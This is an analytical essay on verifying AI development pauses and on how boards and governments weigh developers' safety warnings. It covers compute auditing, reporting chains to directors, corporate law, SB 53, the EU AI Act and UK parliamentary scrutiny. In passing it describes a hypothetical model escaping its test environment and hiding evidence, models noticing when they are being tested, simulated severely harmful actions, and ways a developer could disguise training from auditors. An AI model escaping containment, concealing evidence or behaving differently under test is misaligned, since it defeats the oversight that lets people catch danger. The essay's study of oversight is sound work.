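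The biology filters are probably the most informative item on Amodei's list. They block legitimate scientists every day, customers can see the effect, and Anthropic could relax them at any time. If Anthropic thought the risk was imaginary, it would have a strong reason to do so. It may also keep the filters because it fears being sued over one terrible incident, but that fear would itself suggest that it takes the possibility seriously. The filters are useful evidence because developers can publish very little in this field.

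The compute deals are the most important item on Calvin's list. A company that expected to slow down sharply would hesitate to commit to $500 billion of computing. But Anthropic could use the capacity to serve customers or do safety research, so the deals don't prove that it expects to keep scaling at full speed. Amodei also has a point that older contracts reveal little about what he believed by September, but new contracts of that size would be harder to reconcile with his warning.

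### How outsiders could check a pause

Outsiders have had to rely mainly on the companies' own accounts of the 2026 pauses. The policy researcher Miles Brundage is cautiously optimistic that outsiders could get better evidence, as he explains in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. AI development needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can track, and inspectors already visit chemical factories without revealing trade secrets.

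With compute accounting, an auditor multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the pause and asks the developer to account for all the resulting chip-hours. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips pauses for two weeks, or 33.6 million chip-hours. If its records of customer use, safety tests and idle time cover 90% of the total, the missing 10% is enough to run 10,000 chips for the full two weeks. That would allow a substantial training experiment, so the records have to be very accurate. They also have to include any chips the developer rents.

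An auditor can know that a chip was busy without knowing what it was doing. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers. A developer could pass off a training run as customer traffic unless the auditor compared samples with billing records.

Training records can help show that a slowdown is real. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should save occasional snapshots of a model's weights while the developer records the data and settings it used between them. An inspector could then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training from one snapshot and check whether it produces the next. During a pause, new snapshots should stop appearing. The method makes it hard to falsify the history of a known run, but it can't reveal a run on chips that the inspectors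 don't know about.

Inspectors can also visit the data centres to count chips, read electricity meters and examine the network. A very large training run usually needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, so a developer could disconnect the fastest links between them during the pause. Patell and Guest call a step that makes it difficult or impossible to break a promise a "foreclosure guarantee". Disconnecting the links would be a modest one, because the developer could reconnect them after the inspectors left, unless the inspectors installed seals or monitoring devices. It also wouldn't stop smaller experiments, which don't need those links.

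Staff interviews can reveal things that machines don't record, such as the purpose of an experiment. Brundage suggests rewarding people who report false claims, like the bounties the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for tips about financial fraud. A tip might concern a hidden data centre, or a company that shows its auditors the wrong model. But employees who own shares could lose money by speaking up, and only a few people may know about a secret project. Brundage notes that people "currently" make the decisions about AI development. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer employees may know enough to report a violation.

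Combining these methods would make cheating harder, since a developer would have to evade all of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent approaches, ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, but cautioned that many of the necessary technologies had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

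Even perfect verification shows only that a developer kept to the terms of its pause, and those terms may leave out the work that matters most. Researchers usually test new training methods in small runs first. If those runs continue during the pause, or if staff keep using existing models to write code and design experiments, the developer can come out with better methods and make up some of the lost time. METR found that AI assistance was probably the main reason Anthropic's progress had sped up, and a pause that covered only large training runs would leave most of that assistance in place.

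By this standard, OpenAI's September pause was shorter than its August one but stricter, because it applied to internal use of frontier models. An auditor could check such a rule by looking at logs of employees' requests to the models. Exceptions would be harder to check. OpenAI sensibly used AI agents to test its defences during the pause, but work that teaches a company how agents find security flaws can also help it build more capable agents. The auditor would have to read samples of the work and judge what it was for.

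A short pause also leaves little time to arrange any of this. METR needed about 11 weeks to study the pace of research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. A developer that wants outsiders to confirm a pause therefore needs to give evaluators access before it stops. METR's embedded team at Anthropic might already be able to confirm one. At OpenAI, METR's first project covers a single large training run, so METR could probably tell whether that run had stopped but would be much less likely to see what the company was doing with its other chips.

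## What a board needs before it can authorise a slowdown

Directors can order a developer to stop training a model, and they can usually dismiss a chief executive who refuses. But most directors work part-time, few could run a dangerous-capability evaluation, and management usually writes their board papers. At Anthropic, managers also sit on the board. Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

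The sums involved give directors good reason to ask for strong evidence. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second. If a slowdown held revenue flat for a quarter in which it would otherwise have grown another 47%, Anthropic would forgo about $8 billion in revenue in that quarter alone. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a pause of several months, but it would still have to make these payments.

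### How a finding reaches the directors

Suppose a researcher finds that an unreleased model can escape from its test environment and hide the evidence. The researcher tells a team leader, who decides whether the result is real or a bug. The team leader tells the executive in charge of the safety framework, who judges whether it crosses a threshold. That executive tells the chief executive, who decides what to put in the board's papers.

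People can soften the finding at each step on its way to the board without lying. The team leader has seen many strange results turn out to be bugs and may dismiss this one too, as Anthropic's staff did with some correct warnings. Summaries also lose detail. The researcher may write that the model escaped in three of ten runs and nobody knows why. The next person may write that it escaped in some runs under artificial conditions, and the directors may read that testing has identified areas for further work. All three statements are accurate, but only the first would make a director ask to stop training.

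A chief executive may reasonably want to understand a problem before reporting it to the board, and delay is easy to justify because another week of testing nearly always improves the evidence. Meanwhile the training run continues, and the directors may not hear about the problem until the model is finished and the sales team has promised it to customers.

A finding can also look more alarming by the time it reaches the board. Safety teams compete with other teams for resources, which gives them a reason to present their most frightening run. In a draft of its share-offering prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it has to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company had separately said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week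 in July. A chief executive who has publicly called for a slowdown may also emphasise results that support the call.

If a serious finding has to pass through four people to reach the directors, and each passes it on intact 90% of the time, it arrives intact only 66% of the time. Suppose an outside evaluator also reports to the directors separately and would catch the same problem 80% of the time. The chance that the directors hear about it by at least one route rises to 93%, provided the two routes fail independently. The second route will also bring more false alarms, so directors need help deciding which reports to take seriously.

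### Routes around management

American law deals with a similar problem in company accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The committee can also hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and it must give employees a way to raise accounting concerns anonymously. A developer's board could adopt the same arrangements for safety.

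The head of evaluations would then send results to a board committee and the chief executive at the same time, and would regularly meet the directors without other managers in the room. The chief executive would need the committee's consent to dismiss that person or cut their pay. Otherwise few people would risk reporting bad news directly to the board.

The committee also needs a technical adviser who doesn't work for management. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan's industry has long judged evidence about dangerous products, but neither man made his career in AI research. An adviser could ask how many tests the team ran, what would change its mind, and how often a harmless model would produce the same result.

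Outside evaluators are most useful to directors who appoint them and receive their reports directly. If management summarises the report, the directors still depend on management to explain the finding. A regular private meeting between METR's team at Anthropic and the safety and risk committee would require very little of the company.

Employees who disagree with management need protection too. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic dangers. It also requires developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with directors at least once a quarter. OpenAI's whole September pause lasted 11 days, so urgent reports should go to directors at once. The board can also ask dissenters to write a page of their own for its papers, because directors should know if a third of the team thinks the result is a bug before they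 give up billions of dollars.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware corporations. Delaware judges rarely second-guess a business decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal conflict and acted in good faith. This principle, the business judgment rule, can protect a decision to give up revenue. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court denied this protection to directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement, finding them grossly negligent. Many companies have since adopted charter clauses that spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith.

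Directors who ignore a danger can be found to have acted in bad faith. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, they have to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and to respond to the warnings it produces. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed because the board seemed to have no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

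Such suits are hard to win and mostly concern breaches of existing law, so a court might not extend them to a warning about a catastrophe that no law yet addresses. But a developer would struggle to argue that the safety of its models is less central to its business than food safety was to Blue Bell's ice cream business.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report, provided they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. A director who relies on an evaluator with a public record of disagreeing with developers is therefore in a stronger position than one who relies on a consultant the chief executive hired at short notice.

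Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors consider more than profit. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's directors have to balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders", the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose.

Suppose a three-month pause costs $8 billion and cuts the chance of a disastrous botnet by three percentage points. The botnet would do $400 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay $50 billion. Pausing therefore avoids an expected loss of $1.5 billion for the company and $12 billion for everyone combined. A board that counted only its shareholders' money would refuse to pause, but it could reasonably agree if it counted the harm to everyone.

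The law lets directors reason this way but does little to make them. Only shareholders can sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, not the people a model harms. In a listed company, those suing must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

A documented and independently reviewed finding helps the board defend its decision later. If the danger never materialises and shareholders sue over the lost $8 billion, the court would look mainly at what the directors knew and did when they decided. A dated file containing the original results, the outside review, the dissenting views and the cost of each option would be good evidence that they acted carefully. Such a file would also help a board that examined a warning and decided to carry on.

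### OpenAI in November 2023

Directors also have to persuade the people who can undo their decision without going to court. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. The board had as much formal independence as any in the industry, because a nonprofit then controlled OpenAI and the nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase profits for investors.

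Altman returned five days after OpenAI's board dismissed him. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes this to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who had all voted for the dismissal, left the board. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed the employees' letter after the vote.

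The law firm WilmerHale investigated Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI and attributed it to a breakdown in trust between him and the board. Many people had assumed that the directors had seen something frightening in the company's research, but WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors acted within their authority, but they moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

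This conclusion deserves some caution because OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. So safety was probably part of the dispute, but her complaint was about his honesty, and she did not claim that the board had found a dangerous model.

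The board did have some evidence. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that he had prepared for the outside directors. Much of it came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and he had relied on her account without checking all of it. If the directors had asked an outside lawyer to test the memo first, they might have dropped its weaker claims or been able to publish the stronger ones. Instead, employees had to choose between trusting a chief executive they knew and believing an accusation made without details.

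The episode is poor evidence about whether a board can stop dangerous research, because this board wasn't trying to. It is better evidence that legal authority isn't enough when employees and investors don't believe the reasons for a decision. Better reasons might still not have persuaded the staff, because they had a lot of money at stake.

### The Trust, the committee and the accord

Anthropic's investors and clients asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. Time reports that Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it couldn't. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust of up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can remove those directors but cannot directly dismiss Amodei, the chief executive.

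Early in October 2026 the Trust had less influence than these rules suggest. One of the four board seats it fills was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The chief executive can break a tie, so the Trust's directors could not have imposed a pause on Amodei without winning over one of the others. loops also notes that Anthropic has to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but that the trust agreement was not public. *The Filing*, by thesythesis.ai, reports that the Trust can request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. If so, the trustees can get evidence that doesn't depend entirely on management.

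Anthropic's seven founders have their own protection from investors through a single share they hold jointly, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although not on the election of the Trust's directors. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts of the company's prospectus and found that the founders' share was missing from the first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

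Investors therefore can't vote out Anthropic's board for slowing down. But in 2023 OpenAI's directors lost the support of their staff, not a shareholder vote, and Anthropic's staff likewise own shares and could leave. Israel's confidence seems justified about hostile investors, but less so about an employee revolt.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Safety and Security Committee. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, the committee has a more direct way to stop a product than Anthropic's Trust has. But halting a release may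 come too late, since one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased research system.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would spread a version of these arrangements to six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to have internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Its value to directors will depend largely on whether the auditor works for the committee or for management. The auditors will also need something definite to audit, and Ajeya Cotra doubts the field can provide that yet.

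Even an independent and well-informed committee can still decide that its company must keep up with its rivals. Zvi quotes Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic responded to the accord by saying "you can't do safety from second place". A board that accepts this will find it very hard to approve a unilateral pause, however strong the evidence.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic put its position on slowing down into a legally binding form when it sold shares to the public. It published its prospectus, part of a registration document called an S-1, in late October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy in such an offering can recover losses caused by a materially false or misleading statement in the S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully,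 but the company can't. Investors can also sue over a misleading blog post, but they generally have to prove that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so a serious misstatement could be extremely expensive. Before the public filing, The State of AI argued that for five years existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that the company would now have to describe it in a document its officers and directors signed.

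Warnings about risk take up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In an earlier draft, it conceded that models' awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety.

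These warnings are weaker evidence of danger than they look, because a company's lawyers would want them included even if its managers thought the danger remote. Investors sue when a company hides a risk that later costs them money, but they have little to sue over if it lists a risk that never materialises. The wording is also milder than what some staff say in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%. thezvi thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the filing.

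Anthropic's statements about its own plans are more informative, because investors would have strong grounds for complaint if it hid an intention to give up revenue. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause only if several leading developers in more than one country stopped under the same conditions. The S-1 takes the same position, according to thezvi's reading. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic's directors had no plan for a large unilateral slowdown when they signed the S-1.

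Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. A court could test this specific claim about the past against the company's records, so it deserves more trust than the same claim in a blog post. The disclosure supports Anthropic's claim that it will accept some delay for security, but it is not evidence that Anthropic judged the model itself too dangerous to train.

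Other passages would help directors who later decided to slow down. Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a similar warning from the September draft, that its decisions might conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Shareholders who bought after reading this would find it harder to argue that they had no warning of a slowdown.

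On the day of the listing, Amodei went further than the S-1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He did not make the promise conditional on what rivals do. Anthropic could reconcile his promise with the S-1 by holding back individual models while continuing its research at full speed, but the two would give conflicting guidance to a board deciding whether to stop that research.

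Investors don't seem to expect a costly slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might value the shares less because of the company's public purpose, but Anthropic priced them at $83 and they opened at $111.50. Directors who now received convincing evidence of danger would have to decide quickly what to disclose, because US law generally bars them from selling their own shares while they have important information that isn't public.

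## Getting governments to believe and act

A board can slow down only its own company, so a developer that wants its rivals to slow down too will probably need governments, which can compel companies and negotiate with each other. Officials usually see less of the evidence than directors do. Those who believe a warning then have to persuade the legislators, voters and allies they answer to, who see even less.

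A developer's private evidence can reach a government by five main routes.

| Route | What officials can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access for a testing institute | How the model performs on the institute's own tests | The company's choice of models, and its account of training and internal use |
| Confidential filing | Whether the company tells the state what it tells the public | The tests behind the summary |
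| Classified work | Abilities that nobody could safely test in the open | Little, but everyone without clearance has to trust the agency |
| Compelled disclosure | Original records, including embarrassing ones | That the company has handed over everything it should |
| Public testimony | Whether executives will commit themselves to a claim on the record | Nearly all the evidence |

### Testing institutes need the company's consent

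AISI's tests gave British officials a result on Claude Mythos Preview from outside Anthropic. But AISI has no legal right to test a model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* identified the model as Mythos 5.1 and reported that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organisations after a US government review.

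In Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. An improvement that large is worth checking, but AISI had no pre-release test of its own to compare with it. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes how University of Oxford researchers had warned MPs about this kind of dependence in July.

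Companies have also interpreted their voluntary promises loosely. At a 2024 summit, Google and other developers promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies had tested them. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document describing how a developer built and tested a model. Google published a simplified six-page version three weeks later.

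Governments can make the problem worse by keeping the tests secret. In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). This means outsiders can't tell when a result is missing. Even Parliament has had trouble getting information. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained in September that his committee had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting.

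The British government's ties to developers also affect how far people trust its judgement. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers why Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a state research funding agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. ARIA doesn't test Anthropic's models, but a sceptic could reasonably ask how independent of Anthropic the government is.

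### The rules in California, the EU and Washington

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

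SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Faster AI research isn't on the list, so a developer worried about it would have to report it as a possible cause of one of these incidents.

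The office receives a summary and has no right under SB 53 to inspect the tests behind it. A summary can leave out a lot without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and a legislator would probably react differently to "about 2" than to "not yet 2".

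SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission of such a model within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

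The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company matched Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter for a year, 3% of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion. But the Act mainly applies to models that developers put on the European market. The evidence for a warning is likely to be in the records of a research model that runs only on servers in the United States, and the Commission might have difficulty getting those records.

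The US government relies on developers' cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order (14409) that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing requirement.

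The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a developer can decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the danger. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so the order has no obvious place for evidence about biology or the pace of AI research.

Some tests have to be classified. A company's staff can't tell whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct if the answer is a state secret, which is one reason the US National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic on testing Claude. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres,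 such as the one run by MITRE, which have security clearance and don't depend on developers for money. Semafor reports that the administration has also declined to publish its framework, which groups on both the left and the right have asked for. A description of who reviews a model and how would be much less useful to attackers than the test questions might be.

### Mythos and the bank chiefs

In April 2026 American officials acted on a developer's warning within days. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of major US banks to a meeting in Washington and urged them to prepare for attacks using models like Mythos.

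Only some of what Bessent and Powell had been shown is public. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. It had also published its three examples of repaired flaws and a technical account of its tests. The results from AISI and Mozilla came out later, so the public evidence available to the officials came mostly from the company, though they may have had private test results of their own. The bankers seem to have received a warning without a demonstration, although JPMorganChase was one of the first partners with access to the model.

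The administration had no obvious wish to do Anthropic a favour, since the company was suing to overturn the Defense Department's supply-chain-risk label (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Officials who distrusted Anthropic still thought its warning was worth passing on, which is better evidence that the warning was credible than the same reaction from officials friendly to it.

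They also weren't asking for much. An action is worth taking if the probability of danger, multiplied by the harm the action would prevent, is greater than its cost. Suppose checking their defences would cost banks $1 billion and prevent $50 billion of damage if the danger is real. The checks are worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 2%. A slowdown that costs $500 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of damage is worthwhile only above 50%. In the worked example, a bare warning raised an official's belief in the danger from 10% to 17%, which is easily enough to justify a meeting with bankers but not a slowdown.

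Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* credits Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber with reshaping the administration's approach to AI. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft of the June order would have made government review mandatory. In the summer, officials went further and required Anthropic to suspend access to advanced models.

### Evidence or interest in September

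Dario Amodei asked in September for a slowdown of the whole industry. In response, Trump dismissed fears about AI as "sick conspiracies" and rejected calls for new guardrails, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

The evidence was weaker than in April, because Amodei's main claim was about research inside the companies, and METR's assessment of Anthropic was still two months away. Even someone who accepted the claim could doubt that it justified a slowdown, so a government could have rejected Amodei's request in good faith.

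But interests had already affected the administration's AI policy that year. In late May the White House had invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order very similar to the one he signed in June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. The draft had a 90-day review period, which the signed order cut to 30 days. Models hadn't become less dangerous in the few days between, so a change in the evidence probably doesn't explain the cut. Mondaq describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials concerned about national security and those opposed to regulation.

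Evidence of danger may not persuade an official who thinks a slowdown would cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose an official thinks the slowdown would give China an advantage worth $600 billion, on top of $500 billion in other costs. The total of $1.1 trillion is more than the $1 trillion of harm the slowdown would prevent, so the official should refuse even if the danger is certain. Better tests of the models wouldn't change that. A developer would have to offer a cheaper slowdown, or a credible way to get China to slow down too.

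Trump's emphasis on China suggests that rivalry with China was a large part of why he said no in September. The weak evidence made it easier to refuse, but he did not ask for better evidence. Sincere concern about China and pressure from companies that dislike regulation could each have led him to refuse, and his public statements don't show how much each mattered.

Governments also have options that are much less disruptive than a slowdown. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they should preserve their ability to restrain AI later, even if they see no need to restrain it now. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model, and nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted. A government that waits for certainty may therefore lose its ability to act. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research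 Institute, which considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, but someone who thinks the chance of danger is 17% could also support tracking where the processors are.

### Demands for the underlying records

Other parts of the US government did ask for more information. In September Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can compel companies to answer questions and produce documents, and the law limits its freedom to publish trade secrets. But it usually protects consumers and competition, so it may be better at finding out whether a company misled customers than at judging whether AI research is accelerating dangerously.

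thezvi recounts that after METR published its redacted report in November, the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. With a subpoena, Congress could obtain the pages METR couldn't publish and the emails and test results METR never saw. The main obstacle is political, because committees usually need the majority party's support to issue one.

Congress can also question executives in public, with mixed results. In *AI #197*, thezvi relayed reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia mostly told Congress he didn't know or couldn't recall. Lying to Congress is a crime, but it is hard to prove that a witness remembers something.

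On 13 October, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told Byrne's committee of British MPs that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This made OpenAI's reason for stopping the release somewhat more specific, although the MPs couldn't check it. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Anthropic said it would withdraw a model if AISI or the intelligence agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous, while OpenAI said it would investigate immediately and could halt the model's training or deployment. Both added that they can't always switch off a model that another company hosts. These promises are useful because MPs can quote them later, though each company would still decide what counts as convincing.

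The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee's MPs want a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and pause dangerous training. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept. Separating these jobs would help avoid the problem critics see at the NSA, where one official does both.

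Byrne wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, on 27 November. According to Faisal's *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (2026), Byrne asked for the basis of each redaction and for METR's unredacted report or some other access to the missing material, with a deadline of 4 December. The missing material included indicators of progress in algorithms, analysis of what might limit further progress, and forecasts of future models' results. As of 29 November, it was unclear whether Anthropic would agree.

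Anthropic could meet the second request more easily, because a log of reasons needn't reveal the details to rivals. Even METR's specialists were unsure how to interpret the missing evidence, so MPs would probably need help from AISI or another technical adviser.

Commons committees can formally send for papers, but this power is weak against a company that keeps its records abroad. In 2018 another committee got around this by ordering an American software executive who was visiting London to hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. The committee then published many of them. Byrne could cite the episode as proof that Parliament can obtain documents from American companies, though Anthropic could also cite it as a reason not to give Parliament anything it wants to keep secret.

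### The AISI letter

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that AISI had written to him about AI companies using AI to build their next models (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI found evidence that this was speeding up development, but was highly uncertain how far the process would go. It concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*).

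The warning was similar to Amodei's, but AISI has no model to sell or shares to protect. Burnham released the letter, created a Cabinet committee on AI and planned to make AI safety a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The weekend before, he had questioned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about their own research, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

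AISI's independence makes its letter more persuasive, but the passages Burnham read out gave AISI's judgement without the measurements behind it. If AISI was relying on METR's assessment, the letter is an expert opinion on existing evidence and shouldn't count as a second measurement. Burnham's measures didn't oblige any developer to slow down, so they don't show much about whether he would accept the downsides of forcing one to.

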